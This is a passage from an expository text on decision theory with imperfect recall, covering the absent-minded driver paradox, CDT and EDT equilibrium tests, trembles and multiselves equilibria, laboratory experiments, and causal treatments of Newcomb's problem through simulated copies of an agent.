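No path visits either information set twice, so the CDT and EDT tests agree here, and both accept going left twice. They would accept it however large the payoff for going right twice, so the loss has no limit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* compares this to a team whose members fail to coordinate. Going right with probability 1/3 at each set is also an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of only 2/3.

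An agent that remembered its first choice would not get stuck. After going right once, it would remember doing so and go right again. It could foresee this at the start, so it would value going right at 2. Forgetting prevents this because the later choice can no longer depend on the earlier one.

An evidential reasoner could escape the poor plan by treating its choice at one information set as evidence about its choice at the other. But this kind of inference across information sets exposed Beauty to Conitzer's Dutch book in the white and black rooms.

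### How much should the test do?

Aumann and colleagues answer these examples by having the driver choose his plan at the planning stage. With payoffs 1, 0 and 2, he chooses in the bar never to exit, and at each intersection he finds that continuing is still best. The poor equilibria still exist, but a driver who planned properly is not in one.

Choosing the best equilibrium works, but the test then adds little, because this choice is just as hard as choosing the best plan. The driver could skip the check at the intersection and lose nothing. The approach also doesn't help a driver who planned badly. If he left the bar intending always to exit, the reasoning that Aumann and colleagues recommend on the road gives him no reason to reconsider.

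A more modest reading is that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a plan to be optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem shows only that an optimal plan passes, so a plan that fails is not optimal. A CDT equilibrium is then a candidate for the optimal plan, just as a point where the derivative is zero is a candidate for a maximum. The test is still useful, since it cuts the new driver's infinitely many plans down to three. This seems the right way to use the result, but it means that passing the test no longer shows a plan to be rational. A driver at p = 1/4 who can compute U has an excellent reason to change his plan, even though neither action looks better than the other.

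A stricter test adds a second-order condition, which requires that no small change of size ε raises U, even through terms in ε². This test rejects the plan p = 1/4 because the second derivative of U is 4, so moving p by ε in either direction gains 2ε². At p = 0.35, for instance, utility is 0.895 instead of 0.875. The test also rejects the plan (C, X) in the game with U = 5 · L · R · X + R · Y. In the left-or-right example, raising both probabilities from 1/3 by ε gains 3ε², so that plan fails too, provided the agent may change the probabilities at both information sets together.

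The remaining poor plans survive because they are local peaks. If a driver who always exits starts continuing 10% of the time, the expected payoff drops from 1 to 0.92. Going left twice is likewise better than any plan close to it. Only a comparison with distant plans shows that better plans exist.

The second-order condition makes sense as part of planning, but it is also hard to justify as part of the CDT test. A driver who counts the ε² terms supposes that he changes his moves at both intersections at once, which a causal reasoner says he cannot do.

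The valley at 1/4 is a minor problem for an agent that searches by small improvements, because the agent moves away from it. If it starts just above 1/4, it ends up never exiting, and if it starts just below, it ends up always exiting.

### Choices that the plan never faces

Both tests can also pass a poor plan when the agent has perfect recall, because they place no condition on information sets that the plan never reaches. Suppose an agent with perfect recall can stop for a payoff of 1 or go on, and if it goes on it can take 2 or 0. Consider the plan to stop at once, and to take 0 if it ever went on. Stopping is the better choice given that going on would lead to 0, and the tests don't check the choice of 0 because the plan never reaches it. The plan is therefore both a CDT and an EDT equilibrium, even though it yields 1 and the agent could have got 2.

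*Imperfect-Recall Games* defends placing no constraint on choices at information sets the plan never reaches. Its reasons are that these choices do not affect ex ante utility, and that judging them would require beliefs about an event the plan makes impossible, which could be formed by many different rules. Changing only the choice at the unreached set does leave ex ante utility the same. But in the example, stopping looks good only because of the bad choice at that set, so the bad choice affects utility by supporting the choice to stop.

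Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, close the gap with small mistakes, or "trembles", a standard device from game theory. If every action has positive probability, play can reach every information set, so generalized thirding defines beliefs everywhere. They then let the probability of mistakes shrink to zero and keep only the plans that pass the test as that probability shrinks.

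In the example, suppose the agent goes on by mistake with probability ε. If it does, it loses 2 by taking 0 instead of 2, however small ε is, so it must plan to take 2. Going on is then worth about 2, and the plan to stop fails. This result depends on measuring the loss at the moment of choice. The expected loss at the start is only 2ε, which goes to zero as ε does.

Lambert and colleagues define four concepts for games with any number of players. In all four, a player can change only its present action, as in the CDT test.

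| Multiselves concept | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agent equilibrium | No single change of action pays at any set that play reaches |
| Nash equilibrium | Also, each player has a plan producing the same play that passes, in the limit, when only that player makes mistakes |
| Sequential equilibrium | In the limit, no single change pays at any set when all players make mistakes |
| Perfect equilibrium | The plans along the way are exact agent equilibria, given a minimum probability for every action |

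With one player, the agent equilibrium is the CDT equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues call their version of Nash equilibrium "somewhat contrived" because judging a whole plan in advance fits poorly with an agent that controls one move at a time.

Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, every sequential equilibrium is Nash, and every Nash equilibrium is an agent equilibrium, but the converses are false. For example, the plan to stop and then take 0 is an agent equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. With perfect recall, these concepts agree with the standard ones of the same names.

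Their main theorem is that every finite game has a multiselves perfect equilibrium, and therefore one of each kind. The proof generalizes Gilboa's two agents:

1. Find the largest number of times that a path can visit each information set, and give the set that many agents.
2. Let chance assign the agents to the first visit, the second visit and so on, without telling them the result. Each agent now acts at most once, so the new game has perfect recall.
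3. Require agents from the same information set to behave alike. Their equilibria then correspond to those of the original game.
4. Give every action a small minimum probability and use a fixed-point argument, adapted from John Nash's, to show that an equilibrium with this symmetry exists.
5. Let the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. Some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is the perfect equilibrium.

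The theorem assumes generalized thirding. Lambert and colleagues leave open whether existence survives under other rules for beliefs.

### An unreached set with a way back

Halpern and Pass have an example that combines an unreached information set with absentmindedness. An agent chooses left or right. Left ends the game with a payoff of 2. Right leads to a second information set, where the agent can end the game with 1 or return to the first set without knowing that it has been there before. On the return visit, left gives 0 and right gives 1.5.

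The agent does best to go left at once. Play then never reaches the second set, so "left, leave" and "left, return" both earn 2, and both are CDT equilibria. Now suppose the agent goes right by mistake with probability ε. At the second set, leaving is worth 1, but returning is worth only 1.5ε, because back at the first set the agent almost always goes left and gets 0. So only "left, leave" passes the sequential test.

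Under the plan "right, return", the agent reaches every set and visits the first one twice, so it gives each of those visits probability 1/2. At the first set, going left is worth ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1, and going right is worth 1.5 on either visit. At the second set, returning is worth 1.5 and leaving is worth 1. Each choice is strictly better than its alternative, so small mistakes (trembles) do not change which choice is best, and the plan is a multiselves perfect equilibrium. Trembles correct foolish choices at unreached sets, but they do not rule out a poor plan whose choices are each strictly best given the agent's choices at other visits. The EDT test does reject this plan, which is worth 1.5, because always going left at the first set is worth 2.

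Researchers disagree about what the agent should think at the unreached set. On the account above, an agent that planned to go left and finds itself at the second set has slipped once and will follow its plan from now on. As Halpern and Pass understand Hillas and Kvasov, the agent should instead conclude that it is a "right" agent, which will go right again if it returns. Returning is then worth 1.5, which reverses the verdicts on "left, leave" and "left, return". Both readings are coherent, and the tree does not specify whether a departure from the plan was a slip or a change of habit.

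### Games with no Nash equilibrium

A single agent that can randomize always has an equilibrium, but a game with several players may not have one. Lambert and colleagues add a policeman to the driver's problem. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits, and a camera guarantees that he catches the driver at the second exit. If the driver escapes, the driver gets 1 and the policeman gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

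Let the driver continue with probability p and let the policeman wait at the first exit with probability q. The driver's expected payoff is

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When q is positive, this curve opens upwards in p, so the driver does better with one of the pure plans than with any mixture. If q is zero, he should always exit. If he always continues, however, the policeman waits on the highway, so the driver prefers to exit. If he always exits, the policeman waits at the first exit, so the driver prefers to continue. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, and because each player has a single information set, it has no EDT equilibrium either.

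Even without absentmindedness, a game can have CDT and EDT equilibria but no Nash equilibrium. In a penalty shoot-out from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, the shooter chooses a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two match. Randomizing risks a mismatch, but always choosing the same side gives the goalkeeper an easy save.

In the policeman's game, Lambert and colleagues find a multiselves perfect equilibrium at p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45. The policeman is indifferent because the driver takes the first exit as often as he passes both, about 38% of the time. At an intersection, the driver believes he is at the first with probability 0.62 and at the second with probability 0.38, and exiting and continuing are each worth about 0.34 to him.

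Existence also allows game theorists to rule out empty threats. Suppose the driver first chooses whether to surrender, which gives both players 0, or speed up. If the driver speeds up, the policeman can cause a crash in which both lose 1. Surrendering for fear of the crash is a Nash equilibrium, but the policeman would not carry out the threat, since he loses less in the chase. Under the usual equilibrium concepts that exclude such threats, this game has no equilibrium. Under their multiselves versions, it has one in which the driver speeds up, the policeman lets him reach the highway, and they play as before.

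Against this policeman, though, the driver's equilibrium plan has an ex ante payoff of only 0.38, while always exiting would earn him 0.55. His payoff curve has zero slope at p ≈ 0.62 and opens upwards, so his plan minimizes his payoff, as it does for the driver with p = 1/4. In the only other CDT equilibrium, the driver always exits and the policeman waits at the first exit. This equilibrium also fails a second-order condition, because continuing with probability ε would raise the driver's payoff from 0 to ε². Adding such a condition to the test would therefore exclude both equilibria and leave the game with none.

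### A plan that stays optimal everywhere

Halpern and Pass still require a plan to make sense at unreached information sets, but they judge it from the start, when the agent commits to it before play begins. The plan must be best overall and also best given that play reaches any collection of information sets, including sets the agent would reach only by mistake. When testing a collection, the agent may change its behaviour there and at later sets. A set counts as later only if every point in it comes after some point in the collection.

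The match-nature game shows why collections are needed. The plan to go on after a left move and choose left, and to stop after a right move, is worth 2.5, while the best plan is worth 3. If the agent considers each of chance's moves separately, the final set does not count as later than either, because play can get there after either move. No permitted change helps, so the plan passes. If the agent considers both moves together, the final set comes after the pair. The agent may then revise everything at once, so the plan fails.

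Since a collection can contain all of a player's information sets, every sequential equilibrium in this sense is a Nash equilibrium. For a single agent, a Nash equilibrium is ex ante optimal, so none of the poor plans above qualifies. The approaches give different results in the example with a way back.

| Plan | U | CDT equilibrium | Multiselves perfect | Sequential (Halpern and Pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
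| Left, return | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Left, leave | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Right, return | 1.5 | yes | yes | no |

Halpern and Pass also prove that every finite game, including the policeman's game, has such an equilibrium if more strategies are allowed. Before play begins, a player may choose at random among several behavioural strategies and then keep to the one selected. The driver can toss a fair coin in the bar between always exiting and always continuing, while the policeman chooses his position with equal odds. With either pure plan the driver then escapes half the time, and randomising on the road does no better. He earns 1/2, compared with 0.38 in the multiselves equilibrium.

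But at the intersection he has to remember how the coin landed. He could remember the toss and still forget an exit he passed later, but then he would have information at the intersection that he lacks in the original tree.

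## What the agent must know about itself and its other actions

The driver who tosses a coin in the bar must remember the result once on the road. The equilibrium tests also require an agent to remember its plan, even if it has forgotten its moves. They depend on further assumptions about the agent's random draws, how often it may return to an information set, and what a departure from the plan at one visit implies for the other visits.

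### Remembering the plan

The CDT test uses the driver's plan to work out both his belief about where he is and the value of continuing. Time consistency uses the old plan only for the belief, because he follows a new plan from then on, which he must remember at the next intersection.

The EDT test requires the agent to know less, since a driver who values continuing with probability q at 4q − 3q² does not have to know what he had planned. If there are several information sets, though, the agent must know what it does at the others. For example, in the game that pays 2 for going right twice and 1 for going left twice, the better choice at the second set depends on the plan for the first.

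An agent that knows the tree can sometimes work out its plan instead of remembering it. With the original payoffs, only p = 2/3 is a CDT equilibrium. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, there are three, so a driver who knows only that he follows a CDT equilibrium cannot tell what he does at the other intersection. He could assume that he chose the best of the three, but then ex ante utility has already determined the plan.

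Remembering the plan too well also causes trouble. Suppose the driver can switch plans on the road and always knows which one he is on. Plan A is to continue and then switch to plan B, which is to exit. He starts on plan A, so he continues at the first intersection and exits at the second. He gets home every night, for a payoff of 4, even though the two intersections still look the same, because he can tell from his current plan whether he has already passed the first one.

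Information sets group decision points but don't specify what the agent knows about its own strategy. In a part of his 1997 paper that Piccione and Rubinstein summarize, Halpern proposes a model with a language for stating that knowledge explicitly. The model borrows from earlier work in computer science, in which an agent knows, roughly, whatever is true in every situation compatible with its internal state. The driver's situation would then include both his intersection and his current plan. If he cannot tell "first intersection, on plan A" from "second intersection, on plan B", he must act the same way in both, so the trick fails.

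Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only contribution to the 1997 debate that tries to enrich the model in this direction. They had listed partial recall of one's strategy among the problems that need a new framework. Such a model is an improvement because it makes the assumption explicit, but the modeler must still decide how much a forgetful driver remembers of his plan.

### Fresh draws and finitely many visits

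A plan gives the probability of each action, and Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the agent's random device works independently at every visit. To see what this assumption does, let the driver's draw favour continuing with probability p at each intersection, and let both draws favour continuing with probability p² + c. Independence means that c = 0. He gets home when only the first draw favours continuing, so his ex ante utility is

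4(p − p² − c) + (p² + c) = 4p − 3p² − 3c.

At p = 1/2, he earns 5/4 if the draws are independent. If the device repeats its first result, then c = 1/4 and he earns only 1/2. If it always gives opposite results, then c = −1/4 and he earns 2. Gilboa's two agents also earn 2 when they divide the roles between them.

When the draws always agree, the driver is in effect choosing between always exiting and never exiting. Never exiting is better, but as before it fails the CDT test. So the theorem that every optimal plan passes the test depends on the draws being independent.

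Generalized thirding also requires a finite visit frequency, since the agent divides by it. A finite tree guarantees this, but an infinite one may not. Suppose researchers wake Beauty twice with probability 1/2, four times with probability 1/4, eight times with probability 1/8, and so on. Every run ends, but each possibility adds one expected awakening, so the expected total is infinite and thirding would give each particular awakening a probability of zero. Halving still works because it keeps each run's original probability and divides it among that run's awakenings.

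All the tests, and ex ante optimality, assume that the agent knows the tree. An agent unsure of the tree can add a chance move at the root if it has a probability for each possible tree. Thirding then gives more weight to trees with more visits. For example, if a driver who never exits thought in the bar that the road was equally likely to have two or three intersections, he should give the longer road a probability of 3/5 once he sees an intersection.

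### Can he depart from the plan just once?

The CDT test also assumes that the agent can change its present action while its behaviour at other visits stays as planned. Aumann and colleagues accept this assumption. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a change now could be evidence of what the driver does later, and they extend the objection to treating a rational person as a set of independent agents.

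Their objection seems only partly successful, because a causal reasoner can grant that departing here would be evidence of departing elsewhere and still disregard that evidence when he chooses. He only has to believe that his present act does not cause the other one.

Suppose both of Gilboa's agents plan never to exit, and each thinks that if it exits, the other will too with probability r. Exiting is then worth 2(1 − r), compared with 1 for keeping to the plan. The causal calculation sets r = 0, which makes exiting worth 2, and the evidential calculation sets r = 1, which makes it worth 0. Each agent does at least as well by keeping to the plan if r is at least 1/2.

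The best randomized plan does not depend on r at all. If the other agent keeps to 2/3, the expected payoff is 4/3 whatever this one does. If the other copies the switch to a new probability q, the payoff is U(q), which is at most 4/3. A switch is therefore worth

r · U(q) + (1 − r) · 4/3 ≤ 4/3

for every r. So a driver who can randomize and has planned well need not settle the dispute. Time consistency rejects his plan only because it applies the match in one direction, to later moves but not to earlier ones.

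The value of r does matter for poor plans. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, an agent that plans always to exit values continuing at 2r + ½(1 − r), which exceeds 1 once r is above 1/3. The bad equilibrium survives only if the agent thinks that, if it changed its mind at this intersection, it would be unlikely to do so at the other.

The dispute also disappears when the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate visits. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket at each intersection he passes, and each ticket pays $100 if the trip ends at C. From the first intersection, the trip has a 1/4 chance of ending at C, so a ticket bought there loses $5 on average. From the second, which he reaches half the time, the chance is 1/2, so a ticket gains $20 on average. A thirder who cannot tell the intersections apart expects a ticket to gain ⅔ · (−5) + ⅓ · 20, or about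 $3.33. Someone who evaluates the policy of always buying expects to gain $5 per trip. Both therefore buy, and neither needs to know whether buying at one intersection is evidence of buying at the other.

### A position is not a state

The driver's belief about where he is is also hard to fit into Savage's theory, which requires that states not depend on the agent's act. The driver's location does depend on his act, because he reaches the second intersection only by continuing at the first, and he follows the same rule at both.

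The usual rule is to maximize expected payoff given one's beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that one could resolve the paradox by dropping this rule when the beliefs concern points whose probabilities depend on the agent's own actions at that information set. The CDT test keeps the rule by holding the other action fixed, so that the present move has no effect on where the driver is. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this independence follows from perfect recall but is an extra assumption once the agent forgets.

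The driver's problem has states that meet Savage's requirement. Suppose his random device produces a number between 0 and 1 at each intersection, and he continues if the number is below q. The state is the pair of numbers, which does not depend on his choice of q. With q = 2/3, he gets home if the first number is below 2/3 and the second is not, which has probability 2/9. Averaging the payoff over all pairs gives 4q − 3q². An agent that describes its problem this way can keep standard decision theory, but it then chooses a rule for the whole night, as an updateless agent does.

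### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that standard methods of experimental economics cannot make subjects absent-minded, so they tested Gilboa's model instead. Pairs of subjects shared a payoff, and each subject made one decision without knowing which intersection it was for. When the experimenters repeatedly re-paired the subjects at random, behaviour strongly supported the equilibrium that coincides with the driver's best plan.

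Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, report that fixed pairs behaved differently, learning to divide the roles so that one exited and the other continued. They also warn that a second person adds motives a lone driver lacks, such as concern for a partner's payoff or a wish to leave the partner a decision. Huck and Müller's result supports Gilboa's prediction for two people, but it cannot show how one forgetful person regards his own other actions.

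Deck and Sarangi tried to produce real forgetting by dividing their subjects' attention. They gave handheld computers to students in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, a subject chose whether to exit on a road map and also matched a letter. Fifteen maps appeared twice each, and a subject's first choice on a map applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. On a later memory test, the 54 subjects averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, where guessing would average 7.

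| Payoffs: first exit, second exit, end | Best probability of continuing | Took first exit | Took second exit | Reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 2/3 | 65% | 14% | 22% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 3/4 | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |

The map in the first row is the original problem with 1 added to every payoff. Under the best plan, a driver would take the first exit a third of the time, but subjects took it about twice as often. The subjects then programmed a car that had to do the same thing at both exits. On this map, 54% of subjects took the first exit themselves but told the car to continue.

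The comparison isn't a fair test of the paradox, because the car could follow only a pure plan, whereas subjects on the road could vary their choices. Someone who programmed the car to continue, as the better of the two options, and then drove by the best randomized plan would also take the first exit a third of the time. The last row is also hard to explain by the paradox. If a subject plans never to exit on that map, exiting once is worth ½ · 2 + ½ · 5 = 3.5 and continuing is worth 4, so even the reasoning behind the paradox favours continuing. Yet 64% took the first exit. Whatever made them exit there may also have influenced their choices on the other maps.

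An experiment in Jena in 2009 removed the first of these problems. Its 144 participants set a probability in both stages, by filling an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". In the planning stage they filled one urn per map, and the computer drew from it at both intersections. In the action stage each map appeared twice, at scattered points among 144 decisions, and participants filled a new urn each time. There was no time limit. In half the sessions, the first appearance always counted for the first intersection. In the others, the computer assigned the two appearances at random, so nobody could know which intersection a choice was for.

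Participants continued less often in the action stage than in the planning stage on all ten maps with the structure of the paradox, in every version of the experiment. The difference was statistically significant in all but three comparisons. On average, the probability of continuing was 69% of its planning-stage value when the order was fixed and 85% when it was random.

If the payoffs are a, b and c in order and the best plan randomizes, that plan continues with probability (b − a)/[2(b − c)]. The time consistent plan continues with probability (b − a)/[3(b − c)], which is always two thirds of that. The 69% figure is close to two thirds, but this is not enough to show that people choose for later intersections as well as the present one. On the most natural reading, time consistency predicts the same ratio for the random order, where the figure was 85%.

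Other results suggest a simpler cause. When experimenters asked participants to guess which intersection they were at, those who guessed the second continued less often, even when the order was random and the guess was no better than a coin toss. On another map, the first exit paid the most, the end of the road paid 30, and the second exit paid only 10. Exiting was clearly best, yet some participants continued in the action stage, which would have been right if they had been sure they were at the second intersection. Time consistency does not explain that choice.

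So people do change their plans on the road, although the CDT test gives them no reason to if they planned well. But they may do so because they half believe they know where they are, rather than because of any view about what else they control. Even a result without this ambiguity would not settle what a rational driver should do, which is what Aumann and colleagues and their critics disagree about.

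### A predictor that runs a copy

So far, the agent's other actions have been moves by the same person at other times, but other things may count as visits too. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box. Evidential reasoners take only the opaque box, while causal reasoners usually take both because nothing they do now can change the contents.

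Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine a way for a causal reasoner to take one box. They credit the idea to several writers, including Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and Jessica Taylor. Suppose the predictor works by running a copy of the agent that cannot tell it is a copy. The agent should then wonder whether it is the copy, whose choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, taking one box is better by

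½ · $1,000,000 − ½ · $1,000 = $499,500.

The calculation is the CDT test with two visits to one information set, one in the simulation and one in reality. It assumes the agent can't tell the two visits apart. An agent that could would take one box as the copy and both boxes in reality, and would leave with $1,001,000. The copy must also care about the real agent's money. This is automatic in a tree, since all the visits on a path share one payoff. A copy that cared only about itself would not have this reason to take one box.

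A less reliable predictor brings back the Sleeping Beauty problem. In Cooper and colleagues' example, the predictor is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, runs the copy on tails, and on heads decides at random whether to fill the box. Taking one box is worth $750,000 ex ante and taking both is worth $251,000. The agent decides once after heads and twice after tails, so a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the copy and a halfer assigns 1/4. Both take one box, because the box the predictor may fill can hold so much more money than the other.

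A causal thirder and a causal halfer can act differently if the predictor rarely runs the copy. If the predictor runs it with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random, taking one box is the better policy when s · $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which means s is above 0.1%. A causal thirder starts taking one box at the same threshold. A causal halfer believes it is the copy with probability only s/2, so it starts at about 0.2%. When s is between 0.1% and about 0.2%, the halfer takes both boxes even though the policy of taking one earns more on average.

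### Environments with loops

The theorem that optimal plans pass the CDT test holds for *memoryless environments* as well as finite trees. In a memoryless environment, an agent moves from state to state, receives an observation in each, and chooses its action using only the current observation. Each observation corresponds to an information set. The environment may contain loops, so the number of visits may be unbounded, but the expected number must be finite under every plan.

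Consider a driver on a ring road with one exit. Leaving on his first pass is worth 0 and leaving on any later pass is worth 4. If he continues on a later pass, he has a 1/2 chance of running out of fuel, with a payoff of 0, and otherwise he comes round again. He never remembers earlier passes. If he continues with probability p, a later pass is worth v = 4(1 − p) + ½pv, so v = 8(1 − p)/(2 − p). His ex ante utility is therefore

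U(p) = pv = 8p(1 − p)/(2 − p).

This function is not a polynomial, but it still has a slope. Its maximum is about 1.37, at p = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. Under this plan he makes one first pass and, on average, 0.83 later ones. Weighted by these numbers, exiting is worth 0.83 · 4 = 3.31. Continuing is worth 2.34 on the first pass and 1.17 on a later one, so its weighted value is 2.34 + 0.83 · 1.17 = 3.31. The two values are equal, so the best plan passes the test.

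Newcomb's problem fits this description if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, because the copy is another state with the same observation. The theorem does not cover a predictor that works in some other way.

### Dependence without copies

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends. In their model, parts of the world called *dependants* act with probabilities that are a function of the agent's plan. An exact copy is the special case in which the dependant's probabilities equal the agent's. They want to justify the plan with the highest ex ante utility when the agent takes all this dependence into account, which is an evidential standard. By contrast, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem had read the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner planning at any later time would still want to take both boxes.

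Their main example is a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to cooperate by refusing to testify against the other. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only Dorothea does. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

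F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

F(p) is also what would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as though this were happening, even though nobody is actually being simulated. There would be six simulated choices over the two awakenings, plus one real choice, so thirding assigns probability 6/7 to being in a simulation.

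As herself, Dorothea loses 2 by cooperating. As a simulation, she affects the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that awakening by 2/3, and this is worth 3 if she cooperates on the other awakening too. The net value of cooperating is

6/7 · 4F(p) · p(1 − p) − 1/7 · 2.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante utility | Passes the test |
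|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

The best plan passes the test, but so do two poor ones, including the worst plan of all. Changing the beliefs extends the CDT test to new problems, but the test still accepts poor plans, as it did before.

A finite number of simulations can reproduce the dependence only if it is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. In a second version of the example, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), which no finite set of simulations can reproduce. Dorothea should still always cooperate, because her ex ante utility is 2.1 + 0.8p.

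Cooper and colleagues offer two ways round this. If the dependence is continuous, simulations can approximate it, and as their number grows, the best plans for the approximate problems approach the best plans for the real one. If the dependence is differentiable, the agent can use what they call *generalised generalised thirding* instead of simulations. This method weights each dependant's expected number of decisions by how strongly that dependant responds to small changes in the agent's plan. It also specifies how the agent's action changes a dependant's probabilities if the agent is that dependant. They prove that a plan passes the CDT test with these beliefs exactly when no small shift towards any action raises ex ante utility to first order, a condition that every optimal plan meets.

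In the second version, Dorothea's own decision has a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's has a weight of 2. Dorothea then assigns probability 0.8/4.8 = 1/6 to being herself. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 in that case and raises it by 3 · 0.2 = 0.6 in the others. The net value is ⅚ · 0.6 − ⅙ · 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

Other weights are also permissible. When Cooper and colleagues treat the same problem with one simulation per decision, the probability that Dorothea is herself is 1/3, twice what it was under the earlier weights, and cooperating has a net value of 4/15 at the best plan. Multiplying the net value by the total weight gives 0.8, the slope of her ex ante utility, in both cases (1/6 · 4.8 and 4/15 · 3). The accepted plans are also the same.

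That is a reason to doubt what the method achieves. When a predictor runs copies of an agent, it runs a definite number of them, and the agent's belief about being one can be right or wrong. But Theodora runs no copies, and nothing in the story makes 1/6 a better answer than 1/3. A causal reasoner who did not already want to cooperate could reasonably refuse to believe that she might be part of her sister's reasoning.

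### Where no belief will do

The method also has limits that no choice of weights can remove. Cooper and colleagues show that, like the original theorem, it requires independent draws at different decisions. They also prove that, for some problem with a discontinuous dependence, the best plan fails to pass under every theory of beliefs that meets three conditions: the theory gives some probability to being any exact copy that exists with positive probability, the copy's action responds to the agent's, and the theory gives no probability to situations that cannot arise under the plan.

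A simpler case shows part of the difficulty. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent takes one box with probability exactly 1/2. The best plan is to toss a fair coin. This plan passes the CDT test only if the agent finds the two actions equally good, so what it would gain as the real agent by taking both boxes must exactly balance what it would gain as the predictor's model by taking one. If the transparent box holds $2,000 instead of $1,000, the fair coin is still the best plan, but the gain from taking both boxes doubles while the other gain stays the same. The agent's beliefs about whether it is the real agent or the model should not depend on the amount of money in a box, so no single set of beliefs can make the fair coin pass in both cases.
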